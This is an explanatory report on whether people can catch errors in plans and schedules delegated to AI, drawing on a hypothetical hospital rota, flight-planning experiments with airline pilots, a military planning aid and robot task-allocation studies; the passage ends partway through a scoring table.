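# How delegating planning and scheduling to AI affects people's ability to detect its errors

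## What a person must do to catch an error in a plan made by AI

Hospitals, airlines, warehouses and offices have long used software to draw up rosters, routes and timetables. Language models now do similar work from a plain-language request, and AI agents, which are language models with access to tools, can also carry out their plans. In most of these settings a person remains responsible for the result, and employers and lawmakers rely on that person to catch mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for human oversight of high-risk systems.

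Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long asked whether people can catch such errors. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, repeat four problems that David Kaber and Mica Endsley linked to automation in 1997: operators fail to identify a problem and step in, trust the automation too much, lose track of the situation, and become less skilled at doing the task by hand. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that a badly designed check can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Knowing what is in a plan, noticing that it is wrong and correcting it in time are separate tasks, and a person can do one without the others.

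### Plans, schedules and task allocation

A plan is a set of steps for reaching a goal. Someone who delegates a plan hands over the choice of which steps to take, what order to take them in, and what to leave out.

A schedule is a plan that also fixes who or what does each step, and when. Someone who delegates scheduling to AI also hands over the work of fitting many constraints together. Gombolay and colleagues note that allocating and ordering tasks under time limits is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. That is a good reason to give the work to a computer. A person can then confirm fairly easily that the schedule breaks no stated rule but, because the problem is so hard, generally has no quick way to confirm that no better schedule exists.

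Task allocation is the decision about which person or machine does which task. It can be part of a schedule or stand alone, and delegating it to AI means delegating a judgement about who or what is suited to the work. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, describe team roles as assigned according to expertise or what the task requires. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads or in files that no scheduling program reads. Gombolay and colleagues explain that researchers keep a human operator in the decision because the operator may know things that are difficult to encode.

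Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. When scheduling is delegated, someone who used to write the schedule now reads one that a machine wrote.

### A rota with two errors

Suppose an AI system drafts the morning rota for three nurses, and the nurse in charge of the ward has to check it before the shift.

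| Time | Task | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–09:00 | Patient observations | Tomas |
| 08:00–09:30 | Medication round | Ruth |
| 08:00–10:00 | Wound dressings | Helen |
| 09:00–10:00 | Admission of a new patient | Ruth |
| 10:00–11:30 | Chemotherapy infusion | Tomas |
| 10:00–11:30 | Discharge paperwork | Helen |

Ruth has two tasks between 09:00 and 09:30. Everything that a reader needs in order to see this double booking is on the page.

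Tomas is scheduled to give chemotherapy but has no certificate for it. The hospital keeps certificates in a training register that the scheduling system can't access. His line in the rota looks like every other line, and a computer check of the rota against the system's own data would find nothing wrong. A person can catch the error only with information from outside the system.

### From error to repair

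Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors again because the intervention has changed the situation. An error in the rota can slip through at five points in this loop.

The nurse in charge has to look, and signs of the error have to be visible to her. Gaube and colleagues point out that the relevant cues may be hidden, late or scattered over several systems. If the software displays only a summary, with every task covered and each nurse's hours within the limit, she can't see the double booking. Even a complete display of the rota wouldn't show the missing certificate, so to find it by looking, she would have to open the training register too.

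She also needs to know enough to judge what she sees. To catch the double booking, she only has to compare the times and know that a nurse cannot leave a medication round halfway. To catch the infusion error, she must know that the procedure requires a certificate and that Tomas doesn't have one. A manager who has worked with him for years probably knows this, unlike a replacement on her first day. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition epistemic access. The person must know enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it, but her knowledge need not be perfect.

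The person must still connect the information in the plan with what they know. The nurse in charge may know that Tomas lacks the certificate and read his name beside the infusion, yet think only about whether the slot has cover. Error detection is the moment she notices that the plan, or the way people are carrying it out, is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. This is easy in a six-line rota, but in one with several hundred lines, even a careful reader can miss a plainly visible overlap.

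After noticing an error, a person must decide to act on it. A reader who has spotted Ruth's overlap may assume that the half hour will resolve itself, that Tomas has passed his course since she last asked, or that the system took account of something she cannot see. Gaube and colleagues connect willingness to act with a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. Sterz and colleagues say the person needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk, and the self-control to follow through.

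Finally, she needs the authority and time to intervene. An intervention means stopping, changing or replacing a plan after the system has proposed or started it; an override is an intervention in which the person's own decision replaces the system's. At 07:00 both errors are easy to repair. Tomas is free at nine and can take the admission, and if Helen has the certificate she can swap with him at ten. At 09:05 Ruth is in the middle of the medication round and the new patient is waiting. If no nurse on the shift has the certificate, the nurse in charge can only postpone the infusion or call someone in. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A comment box that nobody reads before the shift begins would be another example.

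Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseeing single outputs and overseeing the system over time. The swap in the rota protects this morning's patient, but the same mistake can happen again next week unless someone links the training register to the scheduling software.

### Awareness, bias and complacency

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Gombolay and colleagues take the concept from Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A nurse in charge reaches all three by seeing Ruth's name on two lines of the schedule, understanding that the times overlap, and predicting that either the medication or the new patient will have to wait.

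A person can know a plan well without noticing its errors. Someone could recite a whole rota from memory, including who will be where at 10:15, and have no idea that one of the assignments is unsafe. Researchers often measure situation awareness by interrupting people during a task and asking them questions about it, but a good score does not establish that they would have caught a mistake.

Automation bias and complacency can both keep a person from catching an error, and the literature does not always distinguish them. Automation bias is accepting a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition that calls the output a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency is watching a system less closely than the task requires, usually because it has worked well so far. *Complacency and bias in human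 use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, reports that complacency occurs under heavy load, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by the kind of failure that reveals them, with automation bias appearing when the system gives wrong advice and complacency when it fails to give advice.

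The nurse in charge of the ward shows automation bias if she assumes Tomas is qualified because the system chose him, and so doesn't check the register. She shows complacency if she relies on the software to flag overlaps, handles phone calls in the meantime, and assumes there is no problem because no warning appears over Ruth's name.

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong. The term describes an outcome without explaining it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and say it can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. But a person can also follow a wrong plan without bias, so not every error that gets past a checker shows a psychological weakness. If the nurse in charge did open the register, but it was out of date, she over-relied on the system even though she had checked properly.

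People can also make the opposite mistake and override correct output, because they trust the system too little or are too confident in themselves. A person with calibrated trust avoids both mistakes by trusting the system when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong.

### Who has the right to decide

Attempts to grade how authority is divided between people and computers go back at least to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its scale of ten levels of automation remains influential. For plans and schedules, five arrangements cover most cases, and a useful way to distinguish them is by what happens when the person does nothing.

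| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The person plans alone | Writes the rota | No rota exists |
| The system suggests | Writes the rota, and takes or ignores suggestions | The suggestions lapse |
| The person approves | Accepts, changes or rejects a complete draft | The draft does not take effect |
| The person can veto | May stop the draft before a deadline | The draft takes effect |
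| The system acts and reports | Reads afterwards what the system did | The rota is already in force |

If the nurse in charge has to approve a rota, it doesn't take effect until she does, but if she can only veto it, a rota she never reads takes effect with both of its errors. Approval therefore looks much safer, though how much safer depends on whether she reads the rota before she clicks. When the system acts first and reports later, she can only repair the errors, and she may learn of the double booking from the patient who is waiting for Ruth.

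More recently, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classified agents' autonomy by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its work at any time, while a consultant may have to send comments and wait for the agent to revise the plan. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

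*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the "approver" role as one in which the user has to interact with the agent only when it meets a blocker that it cannot resolve on its own. An agent that assigns the infusion to Tomas meets no blocker, because nothing in its data prevents the assignment. The missing certificate therefore would not lead the agent to consult the nurse in charge.

In mixed-initiative planning, the person and the system each make some of the decisions, as when the nurse in charge assigns the difficult procedures and the software fills in the rest. With adjustable autonomy, the right to decide passes between them as conditions change. The software might ask for approval during the day but act on its own at night if nobody answers within ten minutes. The nurse then also has to keep track of whether the decision is currently hers.

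### Counting the errors that get through

The detection rate is the share of actual errors that the person notices. Together with the system's error rate it gives the basic measure of whether a check works:

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a ward's scheduling software makes 1,000 assignments a month, 40 of them wrong. (All figures here are invented.) If the nurse in charge notices 70% of the errors, she catches 28 and 12 get through, or 1.2% of all assignments. If a better version of the software makes only 20 errors, but she reads its rotas less carefully and notices only 40% of the errors, 12 still get through and the ward is no safer.

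The formula assumes that she corrects every error she notices. If she lacks the time or authority to correct half of them, she corrects only 14 errors in the original example, and 26 remain.

A single detection rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors people miss. The 28 she caught may all have been double bookings, and the 12 she didn't catch may all have been missing certificates. An update that eliminated double bookings would then lower her detection rate from 70% to zero, even though she worked the same way and the same number of errors reached patients.

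False alarms must be counted too, because a person who rejects every assignment has a detection rate of 100% but is of no use. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the four possible outcomes of a yes-or-no judgement. With the rota, the checker can flag a wrong assignment, pass a wrong one, flag a sound one or pass a sound one. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines the false-alarm rate as the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases with no signal, which here are the sound assignments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead uses "false alarm" to mean accepting incorrect AI advice, which would be a miss in a count of detected errors.

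With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the nurse in charge flags 48 of the 960 sound assignments along with the 28 wrong ones, so just over a third of her objections are justified. Each objection takes time, and some do harm, for instance if she moves an infusion from a nurse who has the certificate to one who does not. If one in ten of her unnecessary changes introduces a new error, about five more mistakes reach the ward, which the basic formula does not count.

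Counting both rates also distinguishes skill at spotting errors from a tendency to flag more assignments. Signal detection theory measures this skill as sensitivity, d′, which is the z-score of the detection rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. (A z-score converts a share into a distance on the normal curve.) For rates of 70% and 5%, d′ is about 2.2. A colleague who notices 90% of the errors but also flags 19% of the sound assignments also has a d′ of about 2.2. She catches eight more errors and raises more than 130 more false alarms, but is no better at telling a wrong assignment from a sound one.

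What differs between the two is the response criterion, the strength of evidence that each demands before she objects. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the best criterion as a matter of the value of all four outcomes. In the standard form of the theory it is

β = (sound assignments ÷ wrong assignments) × (value of passing a sound one − value of a false alarm) ÷ (value of catching an error − value of missing it)

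With 960 sound assignments and 40 wrong ones, β is 24 if a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. The nurse in charge should then object only when what she sees is at least 24 times as likely in a wrong assignment as in a sound one. If catching an error matters 24 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, as is plausible for chemotherapy, β falls to 1 and a slight doubt is enough. If the software improves until only 20 assignments in 1,000 are wrong, β at equal stakes rises to 49. A sensible checker would then object less often and miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even without becoming complacent.

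## Airline pilots and a computer that proposes new routes

Airliners rarely follow their flight plans exactly. When a storm moves, a runway closes or a passenger falls ill, the crew has to change the plan in flight, together with air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. A route is a series of navigational fixes (named points on the map) connected by airways called jet routes. Whoever changes it has to weigh safety, fuel, arrival time and passenger comfort, using forecasts that may be wrong.

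In the early 1990s, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration funded an experiment in which 30 airline pilots replanned the same four flights with different amounts of help from a computer. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) described it in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. In a longer report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say they wanted pilot and computer to share the work because any program's model of such a complex task is likely to be incomplete. An earlier program called Diverter, for example, scored possible landing sites and recommended the best one, but it ignored passengers' connections and gave the pilot no way to take them into account.

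### Three versions of one planning aid

The experimental software ran on a Macintosh with two colour monitors. One showed a map of the continental United States with the aircraft and its possible routes. On request, it also showed radar, clouds, fronts and winds, both current and forecast for an hour ahead. The other monitor listed each leg of a route with its altitude and turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance.

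In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one fix after another. The computer calculated the most economical altitudes, the arrival time and the fuel, but it never proposed a route.

In the constraints version, the pilot could still sketch. He could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.

The automatic version had both tools and also proposed a route without being asked. As soon as it detected a problem with the original route, it searched for a route with no turbulence or precipitation and drew it on the map. The researchers told the pilot which limits the computer had used, and that he could accept its route, keep the original or develop his own. A person reviewing a language model's draft plan starts in much the same position, because a complete proposal is already on the screen.

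All three groups had the same weather data, and in every version the pilot could change or discard any route before making the final choice.

The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten to each version and trained each pilot on it for about an hour and a half. The pilots then worked through the four flights in the same order, saying aloud what they were thinking. Neither flying experience nor computer experience appeared related to how well they did.

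### A route between two thunderstorms

One of the four flights tested whether pilots would catch a bad proposal. In this scenario, the aircraft has just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, in summer. Thunderstorms are scattered over a wide area ahead, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft can't climb above 33,000. The pilot can go around them to the east or west, but both routes have problems.

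The computer proposed an eastern route when the limits were no turbulence and no precipitation, and a western one when a pilot relaxed them to light turbulence and light precipitation. The automatic version used the strict limits, so its pilots saw the eastern route first.

That route passed between two large, severe thunderstorm cells and very close to the forecast position of an intense cell. It met the limits only because the program treated the forecast as certain. Summer storms in Texas are known to be volatile, and the two cells could easily have grown and merged while the aircraft was on its way. The program could not represent the chance that a forecast was wrong, so it could not leave a margin for error.

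No aircraft flew the route, so "poor" is the researchers' judgement. They picked this flight because they knew the program would do badly on it, and they used real weather data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. They considered the eastern route questionable both on its own and compared with the western one. Two of the pilots who chose the eastern route said in the debriefing that the western one was preferable.

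The eastern route broke none of the rules that the computer applied, so its flaw is closer to the missing certificate in the nurses' rota than to the double booking. But the pilots were better placed to notice the flaw than the nurse in charge of the ward, because they could see the storm cells on the map and knew from flying that forecasts of such weather are uncertain.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one general direction |
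|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith and colleagues write that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment, a difference of four pilots to one. Neither report gives a significance test for this comparison. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so a gap this large would not be surprising even if the design made no difference. The result fits the other evidence from the experiment but is weak on its own.

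Six of the ten pilots with the automatic version avoided the poor route, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. With only ten pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The 60% is also a detection rate only if all six noticed what was wrong with the computer's route, and some may simply have preferred their own.

A detection rate can't be calculated for the other versions, because pilots in the sketching group had no proposal to check, and in the constraints group only those who asked for a route without any turbulence or precipitation would have seen the eastern one. The one pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route had come up with it himself, so pilots can make this error without a computer's help.

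### How an early proposal changed the pilots' reasoning

The four pilots in the automatic group who accepted the poor route did not do so without checking. Nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, although this count may be inflated because one route was already on the screen. They also opened about as many kinds of information as the pilots who sketched. All ten looked at radar, nine at the jet routes and eight at the fronts. The group with the constraints version looked at the least information, and only one pilot in ten there opened the wind display.

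The think-aloud records contain a better explanation. Several pilots in the automatic group noted the computer's eastern route, then produced a western one by sketching it or relaxing the limits. They opened the display of predicted turbulence, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route, and rejected that route. They saw no other plausible option, so they went back to the eastern route.

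One of these pilots, identified as A9, compared the eastern route with the original plan on time, fuel and turbulence before he looked at the weather. He then sketched a western route, but rejected it when he found moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet. Afterwards he told the researchers that he would prefer the western route after all. He evidently knew enough to judge the two routes correctly, but did not use that knowledge when he chose.

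Layton and colleagues identify two things that went wrong. The pilots rejected a route on a single criterion instead of weighing it as a whole, a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky named elimination by aspects in 1972. The pilots also accepted the computer's route by default, and nothing they said suggests they considered how uncertain the weather around it was.

The pilots' choice of criterion made matters worse, because the program had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence and its proposal was bound to do well on the turbulence display. The proposal would have failed a test of what happens if the forecast is wrong. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Lehner and Zirk (1987) had people buy simulated stocks with the help of an expert system. Participants who understood how the system worked did better with it if they used a different method from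 the system's. Pilots who check a route against the forecast it was built on are repeating the system's method.

A flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, shows how the groups differed. A solid line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route, and all 30 pilots went north of the storms. The computer's route stayed close to the storms and turned south at a navigation fix called DPR. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints version and nine of the ten with the automatic version took this route, but only two of the ten who sketched did. Six of the sketching pilots stayed farther north. These differences are statistically significant (p < 0.004).

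The pilots who sketched had to build their route one leg at a time. At DPR they had to choose the next fix, so they zoomed in on a part of the map that showed how close the direct leg ran to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north. Four of them also drew a complete route round the southern side for comparison, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

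Pilots who got a complete route from the computer never had to make the decision at DPR. All but two looked at the proposal on the national map, often without displaying the jet routes, and concluded that it was fine. One pilot asked the computer for a route and selected it after seeing that it kept within his limits, was shorter than the original plan and left plenty of fuel.

The computer's route for the Portland flight was reasonable, so taking it was not a mistake. But most of the pilots who took it had not considered that the forecast might be wrong, which they needed to do on the flight to San Antonio.

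Before the experiment, Layton and colleagues predicted that pilots with automatic proposals would think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee that this would affect the Portland flight. They admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the issue themselves and unintentionally behaved like those pilots.

The researchers also object to explaining the pilots' choices by "overreliance", which they call a shallow label. A designer can't learn from it what to change, but could act on a more specific explanation, such as pilots never zooming in on the leg where the route comes closest to the storm.

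A pilot who considered the uncertainty silently looks the same in think-aloud records as one who never considered it. On the Portland flight, however, the routes the pilots chose support the same interpretation as their remarks.

### Where the computer helped

The sketching group did worst on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, in Illinois. The northern detour had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds, but the southern detour seemed attractive because the storm on that side looked smaller. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in this group had not opened the wind display, so they did not realise they would be flying against the wind. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten with the constraints version.

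The computer was also better at finding the most economical point to leave the original route. On the Portland flight, two of the pilots who sketched left it later than they should have and used extra fuel. On the way to San Antonio, two made six attempts each before drawing the route they chose, and one went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route required.

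Planning by hand did not reliably lead pilots to think about uncertainty either. The sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route had also worked from fix to fix, picking whichever next leg looked safer. He had zoomed in on the area around Denver and seen moderate storms south of Pueblo, which probably turned him away from the west. But he was looking at the forecast. The current weather, which mattered for that early part of the flight, showed no storms there. Because he decided one leg at a time, he never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. On the Portland flight, working from fix to fix had helped pilots notice a risk.

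Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved. Whether involvement helps depends on the problem and on what the software leads the person to look at.

The benefit and the harm are hard to compare. The southern detours on the Oakland flight added an average of about 1.2% to fuel use and three minutes to the journey across all ten pilots who sketched. An airline would face such delays and extra fuel use often, whereas a route between two growing thunderstorms might be rare but far more serious. Which matters more overall depends on how often the program's model fails, and that can't be estimated from four flights that the researchers selected.

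Layton and colleagues judged all the chosen routes acceptable on every flight except the one to San Antonio, whichever version the pilot used. The pilots liked the software. One said that using it was "like delegating responsibility".

The remaining flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had no single right answer. A thunderstorm near Dallas was moving slowly northeast. Going north of it saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, while going south kept the aircraft away from the storm's path. Seven pilots with the automatic version took the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, but the difference was not significant. Ten of the 30 pilots went south. Pilots who rejected the computer's proposal on this flight did so because they were less willing to accept risk to save a little fuel, not because they had caught an error. Counting every rejected proposal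 as a detected error would therefore overstate how many errors pilots caught.

### Dispatchers and brittle software

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, otherwise unchanged. The study examined when the computer's suggestions influence dispatchers for better or worse, and how well dispatchers recognise that a flight needs a new plan and find a suitable one.

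Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on both the dispatchers and the pilots. They conclude that a recommendation can significantly affect how a person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives if it appears early in that person's own evaluation of the problem. A poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

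A brittle system tends to work well in the situations its designers had in mind and to fail in others. The 1997 article lists four causes. Designers may be unable to anticipate every situation. They may deliberately use a simplified model because a better one would cost too much, take too long or exceed the available technology. They may misjudge how the system will behave in certain situations, or make mistakes when they program it. The eastern route came from a simplified model of the weather. The nurses' rota software, which cannot read the training register, is also brittle.

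The usual safeguard against brittleness is to have a person make the final decision. This works best if the person's judgement is independent of the system's. On the San Antonio flight, pilots with the automatic version saw the computer's proposed route before they had formed their own view of the weather, and the proposal affected the judgement they were supposed to use to catch its faults.

Layton and colleagues suggest two changes to the software. The computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn the pilot, or withhold a proposal, when a route passes too close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea. They caution that people may fixate on the routes the computer offers and overlook a better one, or not notice that all of them are poor.

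### Planning before seeing the computer's answer

If an early proposal gets in the way of independent judgement, a simple remedy would be to have people plan first and see the computer's answer afterwards. The flight experiment provides little evidence on whether this works. In the constraints version, pilots saw no proposal until they asked for one, so they could have studied the problem first, but some asked early. One pilot looked only briefly at the weather before requesting a route with no turbulence or precipitation. He received the eastern route, but later rejected it for a western one he had sketched. Three pilots in this group chose the poor route, only one fewer than in the automatic group.

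Hayes, Larson and Ravinder understood the earlier work on flight planning to mean that people who explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's solution were less susceptible to its errors. In *Weasel*, they tested whether the same was true of military planners. Their program, Weasel, lists ways in which an enemy might position its units. An analyst uses such a list to prepare for what the enemy could do, so nobody prepares for a possibility that the list omits.

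Eighteen members of the US armed forces each worked through three scenarios, using a different method each time. In two of the methods, participants wrote a list by hand before seeing Weasel's. One method then let them choose between the two lists, and the other let them revise their own. In the third, they saw Weasel's list before writing theirs. For one scenario, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy defends all the approaches. Two evaluators with army experience scored all the lists.

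Hayes and colleagues report that five participants copied this omission from Weasel, whereas only one made it when working by hand. The five included three of the experiment's five experts, who had at least six years of military experience, so experience evidently did not protect those three from the error.

Four of the five participants who copied the omission had written their own list first. Hayes and colleagues conclude that they did not find the protective effect of planning first. But two of the three methods began with planning by hand, so if the design was balanced, about 12 of the 18 participants used one of those methods in this scenario. On that assumption, about a third of those who planned first copied the omission (four of 12), compared with about a sixth of the others (one of six). With so few people, the difference is weak evidence for or against a protective effect.

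Weasel improved the participants' work overall. Those with less than six years of experience improved the most, and with its help their lists were no longer significantly worse than the experts'. Average quality did not fall even in the scenario with the incomplete list. Hayes and colleagues suggest that proposing a single risky route may be a more dangerous error than giving an incomplete list of possibilities.

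### Losing the skill of planning

Lost skill cannot explain why pilots accepted the route between the thunderstorms, because they had thousands of hours of flying experience and had used the new software for less than three hours. But someone who always delegates planning might forget how to do it over months or years. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, reasons that if pilots can lose their physical flying skills through lack of practice, they may also lose mental skills that software has taken over.

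*Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, tested this idea. The researchers first used a cognitive task analysis, a structured study of the mental skills a job requires, to identify those involved in flight planning. They then ran an experiment to see whether some of these skills fade when people use automation.

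In the first of five trials, held two weeks apart, all participants planned a flight by hand. In the next three, one group continued by hand, a second alternated between planning by hand and using automation, and a third used only automation. Everyone planned by hand again in the final trial, about eight weeks after the first. Participants' manual planning got worse after practice with automation.

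People may forget part of a procedure in two weeks whatever tools they use, and they may also improve with repetition. The group that always worked by hand had the same gaps and the same number of trials, so comparing the other groups with it can separate the effect of automation from those of forgetting and repetition. The alternating group is there to test whether occasional practice is enough to keep the skill.

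The experiment used flight-planning calculations to measure participants' ability to make a plan. Participants did not receive finished plans with errors in them, so the study did not measure how often they detect errors. A decline in the ability to make plans does not by itself show a decline in the ability to judge them.

There are reasons to expect that losing planning skill would make it harder to detect the computer's errors. Someone who can no longer work out how much fuel a leg requires has lost one way of noticing that the computer's figure is wrong. Planning by hand also made some of the pilots on the Portland flight aware of a risk that the others did not mention. But that benefit came from planning that particular flight, so a skilled planner who only reads someone else's route might not get it.

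Judging a plan can also depend on knowledge that has little to do with calculation. A pilot needed to know how summer storms behave in Texas to reject the eastern route to San Antonio, but he did not need to be able to calculate fuel or arrival times by hand. Someone who reviews a computer's plans for months might even get better at recognising its typical mistakes, if they are told which plans turned out badly. Losing practice in calculation is therefore likely to weaken people's ability to detect arithmetic errors more than their ability to detect errors that come from the computer's incomplete model of the world.

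Research on flying itself comes somewhat closer to measuring whether pilots notice that something is wrong. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014) reports on 16 experienced airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. According to the magazine *Flying*, the pilots still flew reasonably well by hand, but without automated aids they had trouble tracking the aircraft's position and diagnosing system problems. Stephen Casner, who led the study, told Inside Science that people tend to keep hand-eye skills once they have learned them well, whereas cognitive skills require them to stop and think.

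Keeping track of position is part of situation awareness, and diagnosing a fault means working out what has gone wrong, so both are closer to checking a plan than flight-planning calculations are. But the pilots in the simulator had already flown with automation for years, and without a measurement from before then, nobody can say how much of their difficulty it caused. They were also flying the aircraft rather than reviewing a route. To find out whether delegating planning weakens people's judgement of plans, researchers could add a task to the two-week trials in which all three groups check the same finished flight plans, some of which contain known errors.

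## A robot that assigns tasks to an assembly team

The pilots in the flight-planning experiment could discard the computer's route and choose their own. Factory workers often have less say over the schedule they have to carry out. Matthew Gombolay, Julie Shah and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this situation with a small team that built Lego models while a robot drew up part or all of the schedule.

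The team had three members: the participant, a wheeled research robot called the PR2, and a human assistant played by an experimenter. They had to fetch kits of Lego parts from two inspection stations, check that each kit was complete, and build it. The participant and the assistant could both fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch. To imitate a real assembly line, the researchers added rules: two workers could not use the same station at once, the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and one particular kit had to be complete before anyone fetched another.

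A scheduling program called Tercio divided the tasks so that the busiest worker had as little to do as possible, then looked for an order that satisfied the rules. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Manual:** the participant decided who did each task.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the participant chose their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- **Autonomous:** the robot assigned every task.

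The robot set the order of the tasks in all three. The participant and the assistant learned by text message when to start their next task.

### Faster work and a preference for the robot

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2014), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had 24 people try all three arrangements in varying order.

| Arrangement | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
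|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Semi-autonomous | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Autonomous | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The team finished almost six minutes sooner when the robot assigned all the tasks than when the participant did. More than four fifths of that gain came from faster scheduling, and the robot's schedules shortened the work itself by about a minute, or 11%. Participants assigned the whole team's tasks only once, so they might have become quicker with practice.

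Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like the semi-autonomous arrangement best. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache", but another said there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Some suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let a person override it, which none of the three arrangements allowed.

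In a longer article with the same title, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) report a second experiment, in which a human colleague took the robot's place. This colleague pretended to write the schedule by hand while an experimenter ran Tercio. Giving the robot authority over the schedule improved participants' opinion of it more than giving the human colleague the same authority improved their opinion of the colleague.

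In the longer article, participants with the robot on their team gave themselves 11 to 12% more work than the robot would have given them, although they could see how long each worker was expected to take. Gombolay and colleagues connect this with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. They recommend giving robots "as much autonomy as possible" in coordinating a team. Neither experiment measured how well people knew what the team was doing when the robot was in charge.

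### A surprise questionnaire after 200 seconds

Gombolay and colleagues measured this in 2017 with 20 new participants recruited from a local university, six men and 14 women aged 18 to 25. Each participant experienced only one of the three arrangements.

When the schedule was ready, the participant had three minutes to study it. The researchers chose this length because people in the earlier work had needed about three minutes to assign the tasks themselves. The article describes no way for participants to change the schedule during the review.

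The team then started work. After about 200 seconds, the experimenter stopped everyone and handed the participant a questionnaire. Nobody had told participants to expect it, because the researchers wanted them to concentrate on the work instead of preparing for a test.

The method comes from aviation, where Mica Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique in 1988. An experimenter blanks the displays of a simulated cockpit and asks the pilot about the state of the aircraft. The interruption can make the pilot fly worse afterwards, and the answers depend on memory, which fades during a long questionnaire. Gombolay and colleagues avoided the first problem by ending the experiment after a single interruption. They argue that any effect of fading memory would be balanced across the groups, since everyone took the same test in the same way.

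Participants had to say what each team member was doing, which task each had last finished, which tasks each had completed so far, and which tasks each would do later. They also had to predict who would do the remaining work if their co-leader dropped out. After each of these five questions, they rated how sure they were of what they knew.

The researchers scored the answers by counting mistakes:

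mistakes = tasks wrongly named + tasks missed, added up over all three team members

Suppose the participant is building kit A when the experimenter stops the work, while the assistant is fetching kit B and the robot is fetching kit E. The participant answers as follows:

| Team member | Actual task | Participant's answer | Wrongly named | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Build A | Build A | 0 | 0 |
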